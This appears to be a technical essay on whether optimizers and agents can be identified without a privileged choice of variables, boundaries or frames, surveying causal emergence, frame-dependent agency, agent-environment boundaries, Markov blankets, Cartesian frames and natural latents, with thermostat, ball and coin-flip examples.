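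Aaronson objects that the gain comes from changing the distribution. If all eight states are equally likely, A should have a probability of seven-eighths, not one half, and the coarse description then also scores 0.54 bits. He argues that when the distributions match, knowing the detailed state always lets you predict at least as well as knowing the block, because the detailed state determines the block.

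Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory, and he defended equal weights more fully in a later paper. Suppose we want to know how strongly a light switch controls a bulb. If the weights had to come from the detailed level, we would have to weight "on" and "off" by the number of atomic arrangements that realize each, which hardly any scientist would do. Equal weights seem reasonable for switches, but they make the scores depend on a distribution over interventions that someone has to choose.

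Another critique, *Causal Emergence* (2022), argues that interventions on Hoel's coarse variables can be highly ambiguous. In the three-state chain, for example, if we group a2 with b and set the system to that block, the chance of moving to a1 next is 0.4 or 0.05, depending on which of the two states we put it in. The paper also finds that the order in which one removes variables from a causal model and coarse-grains it can change the result.

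Another difficulty for a definition of optimization is that effective information falls when many states have the same effect. In Aaronson's system, states 1 to 7 converge on state 1, a contraction of log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. In the winning description, A stays A and B stays B, so the contraction is 0 bits. A system that moved from every state to a single target in one step would be an extremely effective optimizer, but it would have zero effective information under every grouping with at least two blocks.

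Slower optimizers can score well, but their score depends on the time between observations. If we record the ball's position to the nearest centimetre every second, effective information is 9.94 of a possible 10 bits, because most positions lead to different next positions. If we record it every 64 seconds, long enough for every ball to reach the floor, effective information is only 1.02 bits. Grouping the positions by where the ball will come to rest does better, giving four blocks and 2 bits, but the ball never leaves its block, so the contraction is zero.

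### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Supporters of causal emergence have tried to show that it does not depend on one measure or distribution. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) examines more than a dozen measures, finds causal emergence under all of them in a model system with very uncertain transitions, and reports that the choice of interventions makes relatively little difference. Wimsatt's warning about shared assumptions applies here, because the measures share two ingredients, how reliably a cause produces its effect and how far the effect depends on that cause.

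*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) builds a new version of the theory on these ingredients. The score now runs from 0, when all states lead to the same one, to 1, when every state leads with certainty to a different state. Hoel follows a path from the finest description towards coarser ones and credits each grouping with what it adds to the score, so several levels can contribute. He still recommends equal weights but no longer requires them, and gives an example in which a coarse description adds to the score even when states are weighted by the distribution the system itself would produce.

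Hoel discards groupings whose dynamics are inconsistent with the detailed dynamics before he scores the rest. However, he argues that lumpability and causal closure identify valid compressions but do not measure what a grouping adds. He accepts that causal emergence vanishes if every state has exactly one cause and one effect, as in a closed reversible system, but replies that few causal models in science are like that.

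Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend the method from a single path to every possible grouping. A system with only eight states has 4,140 groupings. They keep a grouping only if it scores higher than every finer grouping on the paths that lead to it. One example has five states: a starting state, two that form a cycle and two in which the system gets stuck. They keep five of its 52 groupings, and the one that separates start, cycle and end contributes most. The method thus produces a small class, which is what D needs, but Jansma and Hoel assume that the finest description and all its probabilities are already known.

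*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that choosing a grouping by effective information alone ignores how far the grouping departs from closure. Later work, according to the paper, corrects this by also requiring the blocks to predict the detailed states to a prescribed accuracy, but someone has to choose that accuracy.

On Aaronson's eight states, the 2025 version gives the detailed description a score of 0.18. The score rises with each merge of states 1 to 7, reaching 0.58 with three blocks and 1 with two. Measured by counting blocks, the contraction falls from 2.8 bits in the detailed description to 1 bit with three blocks and 0 bits with two. If D contained all these groupings, the system's status would be undetermined, and the only "no" would come from the two-block grouping, which has the highest score.

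## Can variables and boundaries be fixed before an agent has been found?

Lumpability, closure and causal emergence all start from a detailed description of a system whose boundaries someone has already drawn. For agents this assumes a lot, because it may be hard to say where an agent ends, or which variables matter to it, before knowing what it is trying to do. If we must find the agent first, a class D built from variables and boundaries fails the requirement that someone who had never classified an optimizer could specify it.

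In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give the most direct argument that no neutral starting point exists. They discuss agency, a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, rather than optimization in Flint's wider sense, but any description of an optimizer also involves two of the choices they discuss, boundaries and variables. The thermostat calculations and other numerical examples below are illustrations unless credited to a source.

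### Four commitments behind a verdict

Abel and colleagues define an agent as an individual that is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking each of these four conditions requires a commitment that the system does not determine. The four commitments together make up a *frame*, and the same system can be an agent in one frame and not in another.

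Treating something as an individual commits us to a boundary around it. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which might count as part of the person or as part of what the person is handling, depending on the activity.

To judge precisely whether a system is the source of its actions, we need a causal model, and the answer depends on which variables we include in it. A wall hit by a wrecking ball could be said to perform the action of falling, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings seems to originate the movement itself.

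Any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of some goal, so an account of goals needs a principle for separating real ones from trivial ones. Without one, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it, has the same problem. A reward of zero for everything fits all behaviour, since no action is then worse than any other. Researchers rule out such answers by, for example, preferring simple rewards, but that preference comes from them and not from the behaviour.

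Whether a system adapts depends on which changes someone decides to count. A rule that assigns one action to each input adapts if any change in output counts, because different inputs produce different actions. It doesn't adapt if the rule itself has to change, because the same input always produces the same action.

The argument about boundaries is the easiest to resist, because a person and a person holding a stick are different things, and it is no surprise if they have different properties. Abel and colleagues anticipate this and reply that their case does not rest on boundaries alone. Their other three arguments show that two plausible frames can give different answers about whether a system is an agent. But they also call the choice between frames arbitrary, which needs a separate argument, because one plausible frame may still be better than another. The answer also does not depend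 on the frame for every system. If a rock fails to adapt under every reasonable standard of adaptation, it is not an agent in any frame, whatever one decides about its goals.

Abel and colleagues describe their arguments as purely philosophical. They give no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof, and they say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. The candidate they mention is to choose the frame that predicts or explains the most, in the spirit of Dennett's view that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful. Dennett's account of patterns suggests that this would still leave several frames to choose from, as it did with Jones and Brown. If D contained every plausible frame, then for most systems it would be undetermined whether they are agents.

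### A test for agents that needs a list of variables

Much of the case about causal variables rests on an earlier paper, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their *policy*, or way of choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water as well as a plug would, but it is not an agent in this sense because it would not change if the pipe were wider. The definition is meant partly to settle which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which part is its environment, a question Flint leaves open.

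The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If someone changes the cheese's probability of being on the right to 0.1, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change chooses left. If instead the ice is changed to send the mouse the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, a mouse that has learned this also chooses left.

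To identify the mouse's goal, the experimenter breaks the connection between the mouse's position and the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The mouse still responds to changes in the cheese when nothing further depends on the cheese, which marks the cheese as the goal. An agent adapts its decisions because of their consequences, so the experimenter also checks that the mouse's choice stops responding to changes once that choice has no effects. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the right decisions and goals, assuming, among other things, that agents choose optimally and know about the changes.

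The procedure sorts a list of variables into decisions, goals and everything else, but it takes the list as given. Kenton and colleagues say so themselves, and call a choice of variables a frame. They illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's reading is correct:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
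| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

None of these seems wrong. A designer chooses a blueprint to get correct readings and also to get a certain kind of thermometer.

Abel and colleagues cite this work for the claim that one plausible choice of variables can reveal an agent where another finds none. The thermometer example supports a weaker claim, because all three models contain an agent and differ only in what it decides and wants. So does the *actor-critic* design in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to earn rewards. In this design, a critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor uses those predictions to choose one. With all the variables included, the test finds two agents, an actor that follows the critic's advice and a critic that tries to predict accurately. With fewer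 variables, it finds a single agent pursuing reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate, and both contain at least one agent.

The test uses ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, and *mechanism variables*, which represent the rules that govern the ordinary ones, such as how slippery the ice is. According to a later paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), the test finds an agent when a model includes mechanism variables but not when they are left out, although the two versions are essentially the same causal model. The paper avoids this by defining goal-directedness in ordinary causal models and making it a matter of degree. This removes the arbitrary choice of whether to include mechanism variables, but someone still has to decide which ordinary variables to include.

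Kenton and colleagues also give advice on choosing variables, and someone who had never identified an agent could use most of it. We should know how to measure and set each variable. Its values should cover all the possibilities without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. But they also recommend variables that represent either an agent's means of influence or something inherently valuable, and to follow that advice we need to know which agent we are looking for.

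### Quantities that change with the boundary

The boundary can be unclear even when everyone agrees that an agent is present. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play a video game from images of the screen. Programmers usually shrink the images first to save computation. We can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, so the agent sees small images, or as part of the agent, so it sees large ones. The program runs the same way in both cases, but theorists calculate different values for its situation.

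Jiang reduces the problem to a case with only one possible action. Two situations, A and B, are equally likely, and the action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner therefore earns 0.5 on average wherever we draw the boundary, and it can only predict 0.5 for both situations. If we draw the boundary so that the learner cannot distinguish A from B, there is just one situation with a random reward that averages 0.5, so the prediction is perfect. A standard theorem then guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. If we draw the boundary so that A and B are distinct, each prediction is off by 0.5, and the average squared error is 0.25. The theorem subtracts twice the square root of that error, so it guarantees only 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is useless because the reward can never be less than 0.

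Changing the boundary can change the best behaviour. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula whose output is fully determined by an internal number. Suppose a player wins a point for correctly guessing a coin toss that a computer simulates this way. If the player can't observe the internal number, the best strategy wins half the time. If we redraw the boundary to include that number in the state of the game, the best strategy is to read it, which always wins.

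A player who always guesses heads wins half the time on either account. Jiang makes the general point that the average reward of a fixed policy does not depend on the boundary, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy and keeping score. The best policy, its value and several standard measures of error do depend on the boundary. Jiang also states a condition under which a whole analysis is independent of the boundary. Roughly, the analysis may refer to situations and actions only through the numbers that the learner's own functions assign to them, averaged over data from running the system. He proves guarantees of this kind for a widely used learning method, but does not think theorists should always insist on them, since analyses tied to one boundary are mathematically easier.

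Some quantities can be independent of the boundary even when the boundary is a free choice. In Jiang's examples, the system's behavior stays fixed, while the quantities that vary compare that behavior with what an ideal agent could do. Yudkowsky's optimization power requires a space of outcomes the system might have reached, and contraction requires a basin of states it might have started from, so neither consists only of averages over what happened.

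### Leaving the verdict to the observer

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, accept the dependence on observers and model an observer who watches a system and weighs two kinds of explanation. The system might be a device, which follows a rule linking inputs to outputs, or an agent, which does what would best achieve some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer initially gives each kind a probability of one half, then updates by Bayes' rule as the system acts.

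In their experiments, a yellow triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When it runs in circles, the observer is nearly certain that it is a device. When it goes straight to the magenta balloon, the odds are over 900 to one that it is an agent. A triangle that moves at random has a 92 per cent probability of being a device, though neither kind of explanation fits it well. They remark that the thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

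Another path shows how much the result depends on the observer's assumptions. The triangle heads towards one balloon, then turns and goes to another. If the observer assumes that agents keep the same goal, the path favors the device explanation by about a trillion to one. If the observer allows agents to switch goals occasionally, the same path favors the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to one.

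If an observer uses Solomonoff prediction, the bias from its initial weights fades as evidence accumulates, but agents and devices become harder to tell apart. As in the invariance theorem, a single interpreter can imitate every agent, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting a program's running time, which penalizes such imitations.

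Kenton and colleagues object that this approach considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. A more serious limitation for choosing boundaries is that Orseau and colleagues assume an identified system with known inputs and outputs. Their observer can assess how agent-like a system is only after someone has separated it from its surroundings.

### A thermostat under three boundaries

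Suppose a thermostat checks a room once a minute in winter. If the temperature is below 21 degrees, it turns the heater on, and the room warms by one degree in the next minute. Otherwise it turns the heater off, and the room cools by one degree. We record the temperature in whole degrees from 5 to 36, so there are 32 possible temperatures. From any of them, the room reaches 20 or 21 degrees within 15 minutes and then alternates between the two.

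If we draw the boundary around the thermostat alone, its state is the position of its switch. Once the room has settled, the switch goes on and off every minute. Both positions remain in use, so the contraction is 0 bits. But the result depends on what happens outside the boundary. If the thermostat were in a refrigerator, the switch would end up on whether it started on or off, so the contraction would be 1 bit.

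If the boundary encloses the thermostat, the heater and the room, 32 temperatures narrow to two, and the contraction is 4 bits.

A wider boundary also includes an engineer who checks the switch's wiring and corrects it if it is reversed. With reversed wiring, the heater would come on at 21 degrees or above, and the room would drift to 5 or 36 degrees. Two kinds of wiring and 32 temperatures make 64 combinations, which the engineer's corrections reduce to two. If we leave out the engineer's own states, the contraction is 5 bits.

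We can also apply the test for agents. Suppose that in summer someone replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room by one degree a minute when on, and the room warms by one degree a minute when the unit is off. The thermostat still turns the unit on below 21 degrees, which makes a cool room colder. The engineer would rewire the switch to come on at 21 degrees or above, and the room would settle again.

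| What the boundary encloses | Contraction | Does anything inside adapt to the new unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0 bits | No |
| Thermostat, heater and room | 4 bits | No |
| Thermostat, heater, room and engineer | 5 bits | Yes |

With a one-bit threshold, the thermostat alone is neither an optimizer nor an agent. Together with the heater and the room, it forms an optimizing system that contains no agent. Only the widest of the three boundaries encloses both an optimizing system and an agent. The last column follows the reasoning of Kenton and colleagues, who say that a thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it, since its designers would have built it differently if heaters had cooled rooms. They take this to show that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

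If D contains all three boundaries, the thermostat's status is undetermined on both questions. Always choosing the widest boundary would not solve the problem. If we sealed in all the air, the walls and the engineer and recorded every molecule, the contraction would fall to zero, as it does for a tree in a sealed plot.

### Finding the boundary in the statistics

Perhaps the pattern of dependence between variables could determine the boundary before anyone asks about goals. One proposal uses *Markov blankets*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for networks of probabilities and the neuroscientist Karl Friston has applied to living things. Abel and colleagues mention them as one way to make boundaries precise. We divide the variables into internal ones I, external ones E and a blanket B between them. The blanket condition is:

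P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) × P(E | B)

Once we know the state of the blanket, learning the internal state gives us no more information about the external state. For a cell, the blanket would be roughly its membrane.

The condition does not refer to goals, but it often allows many boundaries. Imagine ten dominoes in a row, where the chance that each one falls depends only on whether the one before it fell. Once we know whether the fifth domino fell, learning about the first four doesn't help us predict the last five, so the fifth is a blanket. The same is true of every domino except the two at the ends. Nobody would call the dominoes on one side an agent, so having a blanket is not enough for agency, and the condition gives no reason to choose one of these eight blankets over another.

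A common objection is that blankets belong to a model of a system and not to the system itself. Suppose a room is cold half the time, and a thermometer reports the temperature to a switch, which is on when the reading is cold and off when it is warm. The reading is then a blanket between the switch and the room. Now suppose that one time in ten, independently of the temperature, a dip in the mains voltage makes the thermometer read warm and the switch jam on. When the reading is warm, the room is cold only about 9 per cent of the time. But when the reading is warm and the switch is on, there must have been a dip, so the room is cold 50 per cent of the time. The switch now adds information about the room beyond what the reading provides, so the reading is no longer a blanket.

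If we record only the temperature, the reading and the switch, the reading therefore no longer separates the other two, but if we also record the voltage, the reading and the voltage together form a blanket. The thermostat has a boundary in one model and not in the other. Requiring a model that leaves nothing out would mean deciding what the finest variables are, which is the same difficulty that closure had.

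David Krakauer and colleagues developed the *information theory of individuality* to identify individuals in biology. It scores possible boundaries instead of simply accepting or rejecting them. We divide a set of components into a candidate individual and its environment, then measure how much information the candidate's present state gives about its next state. A second version counts only the information that the environment's present state does not provide. This seems a promising way to find individuals without considering their goals.

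We can try it on the settled room, assuming that we don't know which minute it is. The switch alternates between on and off, so we can predict its next position from its present one, which gives 1 bit of information. The temperature alternates between 20 and 21, which also gives 1 bit. The two together still give only 1 bit because they change in step, so the first version scores all three candidates the same. In the second version, the switch alone scores 0 bits because we can already predict its next position from the temperature, and the temperature alone scores 0 bits for the same reason. The switch and the room together still score 1 bit, so this version puts the boundary around both, as Flint would.

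But if all sixteen numbers are equally likely, the steel plate with four binary digits scores 4 bits in either version because it never changes. A stable object therefore looks more like an individual than a thermostat does. This is reasonable for individuality, which is only one of the four conditions of agency, but it means the score cannot identify optimizers. The score also compares only the boundaries that can be drawn among components somebody has already listed.

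### Relative but not arbitrary

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) treat this dependence on frames as a reason to reject the whole approach. They argue that it makes agency a property of perspective, and so not an objective feature of any system. They propose to classify systems by how they process information. Systems in the first class respond to inputs without memory, those in the second have memory but transform information by fixed rules, and those in the third change their own rules as a result of their activity. In their view, only systems in the third class can have agency, although belonging to it is not enough.

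The classes seem to depend on a frame too. The paper lists on/off thermostats in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats in the second, although a bang-bang controller is one that is fully on or fully off. In the first class, it must also be possible to work out the input from the output, apart from noise, but we cannot tell from a switch being on whether the room is at 10 degrees or 15. A program that learns fits the third class because it changes the numbers that govern its responses, and so changes its rules. But if we count those numbers as part of its memory, the program has one fixed rule for updating its memory and belongs in the second class. This is the disagreement about adaptation that Abel and colleagues describe.

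A better reply to them is that a relative quantity can still be objective. A passenger who walks forwards at two metres a second in a train moving at 30 metres a second has a velocity of two metres a second relative to the train and 32 relative to the ground. Velocity is objective because there is a rule for changing frames. Anyone who knows the train's velocity can convert one figure into the other by adding or subtracting 30, and everyone agrees on how much faster one passenger is than another.

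Abel and colleagues do not state such a rule for agency, which would be hard to do before defining frames mathematically. But Kenton and colleagues provide part of one by explaining what happens when a model leaves out a variable. If the missing variable was a decision, the variables it directly affects become decisions. If it was a goal, the variables that directly affect it become goals. This predicts the thermometer results, where the thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out and the goal if correctness is left out.

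The rule fails if we leave out both. It implies that the thermometer is a decision and a goal at once, but the test finds no agent, because it requires one variable's rule to respond to a change in another's and there is no other variable. Here the choice of variables does make an agent disappear, as Abel and colleagues claim, but only because the model has become too small to contain one. It would be reasonable to exclude such models from D, and someone who had never identified an agent could do it.

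A more general rule comes from *Cartesian frames*, which Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, devised to study the division between agent and environment. A Cartesian frame consists of a list of things the agent might do, a list of things the environment might do, and a table that gives the resulting world for each pair. For example, suppose a resident controls the heater and the wind controls the window:

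| | Window shut | Window open |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 22 degrees | 16 degrees |
| Heater off | 12 degrees | 5 degrees |

The resident can ensure that the room is above 15 degrees by turning the heater on, but cannot ensure 22 degrees. If we move the boundary so that the resident also controls the window, the resident has four options, nothing depends on the environment, and the resident can ensure 22 degrees.

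Garrabrant defines a *morphism* from one frame to another as a pair of translations. One takes each option of the first agent to an option of the second, and the other takes each option of the second environment back to an option of the first. Translating the agent's option must give the same world as translating the environment's option back. In the example, we translate "heater on" as "heater on and window shut", and translate the second environment's single option back as "window shut". If such a pair exists, the second agent can ensure whatever the first can. Suppose the first agent has an option that leads to a warm room whatever its environment does. The translated option also leads to a warm room, because its result against any option of the second environment equals the result of the original option against some option of the first environment.

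This rule lets us change boundaries, but it describes what an agent can do, not whether something is an agent. A rock can be the agent in a Cartesian frame, with a single option on its list. We can also swap the two lists and treat the wind as the agent and the resident as its environment. No comparable rule seems to exist for the other two commitments, what counts as a goal and what counts as adaptation. In Orseau's experiment, one observer allowed agents to switch goals and another did not. We can repeat the calculation under each assumption, but no rule converts one observer's odds into the other's the way adding 30 converts the passenger's velocity.

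## Could natural abstractions supply privileged descriptions?

Under certain conditions, there is a rule for converting one observer's variables into another's, though there is none for converting their standards for goals. The rule comes from research on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the conjecture that the structure of the world leads a wide variety of minds in the same environment to use roughly the same summaries of it. If the hypothesis is right, D could consist of the descriptions built from those summaries, and we could list them without classifying any optimizers.

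Two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have quite different internal structures, an obstacle the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, reply that concepts converge a good deal in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Artificial neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize, and engineers can often merge separately trained networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways. This evidence doesn't guarantee that two observers' concepts will match, so Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that guarantee a match. They do not apply their results to optimizers. The applications below are illustrations, as are the numerical examples without a cited source.

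### Mediation and redundancy

The theory starts with two *observables*, X₁ and X₂, and a *latent*, a variable that an observer uses to explain them. The observables are usually parts of the world separated in space or time. Suppose a box of sensors in the north corner of a room reports whether the room is warm and whether there is a spider in that corner. A second box does the same in the south corner. The two spiders come and go independently of each other and of the temperature.

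A latent Λ *mediates* between the observables if, once we know its value, neither observable gives any further information about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

This is the Markov blanket condition, with the latent as the blanket. A latent is *redundant* if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A *natural latent* is both a mediator and redundant.

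| Latent | Mediates? | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the room is warm | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the room is warm, and whether the north spider is there | Yes | No |
| A variable that always has the same value | No | Yes |

Only the room's warmth passes both the redundancy and mediation tests. Adding the north spider breaks redundancy because the spider can't be inferred from the south box's report. The constant variable fails to mediate because a warm reading in one corner still predicts a warm reading in the other.

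Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Molecular motion is chaotic, so once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the details of one chunk from those of a distant one.

### Why natural latents translate

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ mediates between two observables and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, whatever the two observables have in common must pass through the mediator.

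The exact case has a short proof. Given any value of Λ, the observables are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), the two ways of reading off Λ′, are independent too. But they are also always equal. If each takes a particular value with probability p, then both take it with probability p, because they are equal, and with probability p², because they are independent. So p = p², and p is 0 or 1. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

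A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so each is a relabelling of the other.

To apply this to translation, Wentworth and Lorell imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses, but she wants a guarantee that it will determine hers. The theorem is that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

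The "if" part follows because Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. For the "only if" part, Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ is a mediator because, once he knows it, learning it again tells him nothing new about X₂. If Alice's guarantee covers this choice, X₁ must determine her latent. Bob may also use X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since it was already a mediator, it is natural.

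In the room, Alice might use the warmth together with the north spider. If Bob uses the south box's report, he can work out the warmth but not her spider. The proof assumes Bob can memorize one whole observable, which real observers with limited memory seldom do. If Bob were more restricted, a less demanding condition might be enough for Alice. Wentworth and Lorell therefore claim only that their condition is the most general "absent further constraints".

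### Two thousand coin flips

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2 × ε_red

The left side is the average number of bits needed to state Λ′ once we know Λ. On the right, ε_med is the amount of information X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Λ, and ε_red is the number of bits needed to state Λ′ once we know only the observable that is less informative about Λ′.

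In the worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and computes the median, which shows which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables. The flips are independent once we know the bias, so the bias mediates between the batches exactly and ε_med is zero. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, since the second batch usually has the same median.

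If the second batch has 600 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads. If it has exactly 500, the majority in the first batch is close to an even bet, which is about one bit of uncertainty. Averaged over all possible head counts in the second batch, the uncertainty is 0.058 bits. This agrees with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the first batch's majority is in doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06.

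The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This bound is loose, since the first batch determines its own median exactly and we need to count the 0.058 only once. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

### Admitting only natural latents

We could let D contain only descriptions whose variables are natural latents over observables that the observers share. Suppose Alice describes a room by its temperature, and her target set is 20 and 21 degrees. Bob tracks every molecule in the northern half of the room. Each of his states corresponds to one temperature, so the set of his states that correspond to 20 or 21 degrees picks out the same situations as her target. This meets the requirement that goals translate between descriptions, but only from Alice's to Bob's, because Bob could have a target involving a single molecule, which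 Alice couldn't express. If both latents are natural, every target translates both ways.

The proposal handles the ball in the valley surprisingly well. Suppose two cameras photograph the valley at the same moment. Each photograph shows the ball's position to the nearest centimetre, and the blemishes in one are unrelated to those in the other. Both observers think the ball might start anywhere.

| Description of the ball | Mediates between the photographs? | Readable from each photograph? | Admitted? |
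|---|---|---|---|
| Position by centimetre | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Half of the valley | No | Yes | No |
| Position, plus dummy variables that no photograph shows | Yes | No | No |
| Position, plus every atom of the grass and air | Yes | No | No |

Recording only which half contains the ball gave a contraction of 0 bits, and neither lumpability nor closure excluded that description. The natural abstractions criterion does, because two photographs of the western half would both show exactly where in that half the ball is, and the description omits this. It excludes the 64-centimetre strips for the same reason. It also excludes the dummy variables and the description by atoms, which blocks both the trick that turned the steel plate into an optimizer and the argument from reversible dynamics. This leaves the position by centimetre, with a contraction of 8 bits.

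Much of this success depends on how much detail the cameras capture. If the photographs were so blurred that each showed only which half contained the ball, the natural latent would be that half, and the contraction would be 0 bits.

The timing of the photographs matters too. Suppose one camera takes its picture at the start and the other 64 seconds later, when the ball must have reached the floor. The natural latent is then the ball's eventual resting place, because the starting position determines it, the final position is the same place, and nothing else connects the photographs. But the resting place never changes during the descent, so the contraction is again zero. More generally, according to Wentworth and Lorell, part of a system's state may be conserved over long enough periods while the rest is thoroughly mixed, and the conserved part is then approximately a natural latent between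 the earlier and later states. Since a system can contract only in a variable that changes, anyone who uses natural latents to recognize optimizers has to take them over different places at one time.

The theorem also leaves the measure open, because it fixes a natural latent only up to relabelling. A quantity x and its tenth root are equally natural, yet the contraction was 6.64 bits for one and 0.66 bits for the other. We could get a measure by counting the values that the observables can tell apart, but it would depend on the choice of instruments. If they register x to the nearest thousandth, the target set from 0 to 0.01 covers about 10 of 1,000 distinguishable values, and the contraction is 6.64 bits whether we use x or its tenth root. If they register the tenth root to the nearest thousandth, the same target covers about 631 values and the contraction is 0.66 bits.

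### When the conditions hold only approximately

The redundancy condition above requires each observable to determine the latent. A variable that meets both this condition and mediation is a *deterministic* natural latent. A *stochastic* natural latent meets a weaker redundancy condition. Once we know either observable, the other must give no further information about the latent, even if the latent's value remains uncertain.

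A commenter on the 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", gave an everyday example. Suppose your mirror fogs and your skin gets goose pimples at about the same temperatures. Once you have seen one, looking at the other tells you almost nothing more about the temperature. You still don't know the exact temperature, so the temperature is only a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic one is probably whether the temperature is in the range that fogs mirrors.

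The distinction matters for optimizers because we have to tell whether a system is in its target set. If the latent is the exact temperature and the target is 20 degrees, we cannot tell this from the mirror. In the exact case, a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that the same holds approximately, with an error larger by only a modest factor, and in April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

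Their own proof followed that August. They first replaced the latent with a new one sampled from its distribution given one observable, which makes one redundancy condition exact. They then improved the result until no error could be reduced without increasing another, and merged the values that led to identical predictions. They justified the replacement step with a formula that is accurate only when two probability distributions are nearly the same, but in their construction the two could differ greatly.

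Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the flaw after about twenty hours of working through the proof. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until the error at that step grew without limit. Measuring errors with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, another way to compare probability distributions, repairs the step but not the original theorem. The translation results in *Natural Latents* still hold because they assume deterministic redundancy and do not use the faulty step. But researchers could no longer be sure that ignoring stochastic latents loses nothing.

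The conjecture itself still looked true. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, searched numerically for the pair of observables on which deterministic latents do worst. For two fair coins, the worst case was when the coins agree about 89 per cent of the time. A constant latent then has a total error of 0.5 bits, because it leaves all the information that the coins share unexplained. A latent that copies one coin also has a total error of 0.5 bits, because the other coin leaves that much uncertainty about it. The best stochastic latent has a total error of roughly 0.275 bits, about 1.82 times smaller. Harwood and Gillen found nothing worse when they searched over observables with three values each, but they had no promising route to a general proof.

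A new proof appeared in August 2026, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. Lorell produced it in about a month with the help of language models and described it as unfit for presentation in prose. Because a valid proof could still establish the wrong statement, another researcher, who had independently written the conjecture in Lean, connected the proof to that version, and Lean accepted it.

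Contributors have since submitted proofs that lower the constant to 698 and then to 96. One contributor has posted a lower bound of 1.948 on the constant, slightly above the ratios found in the numerical searches. The same contributor has extended the August 2026 theorem to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

A stricter conjecture, under which the mediation error could not rise at all, is false. The two coins that agree 89 per cent of the time provide a counterexample. A latent that copies the first coin one time in a hundred, and is otherwise blank, has a mediation error of 0.495 bits and a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent with a mediation error as low as 0.495 bits has a redundancy error of at least 0.5 bits, a hundred times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the latent copies the coin less often.

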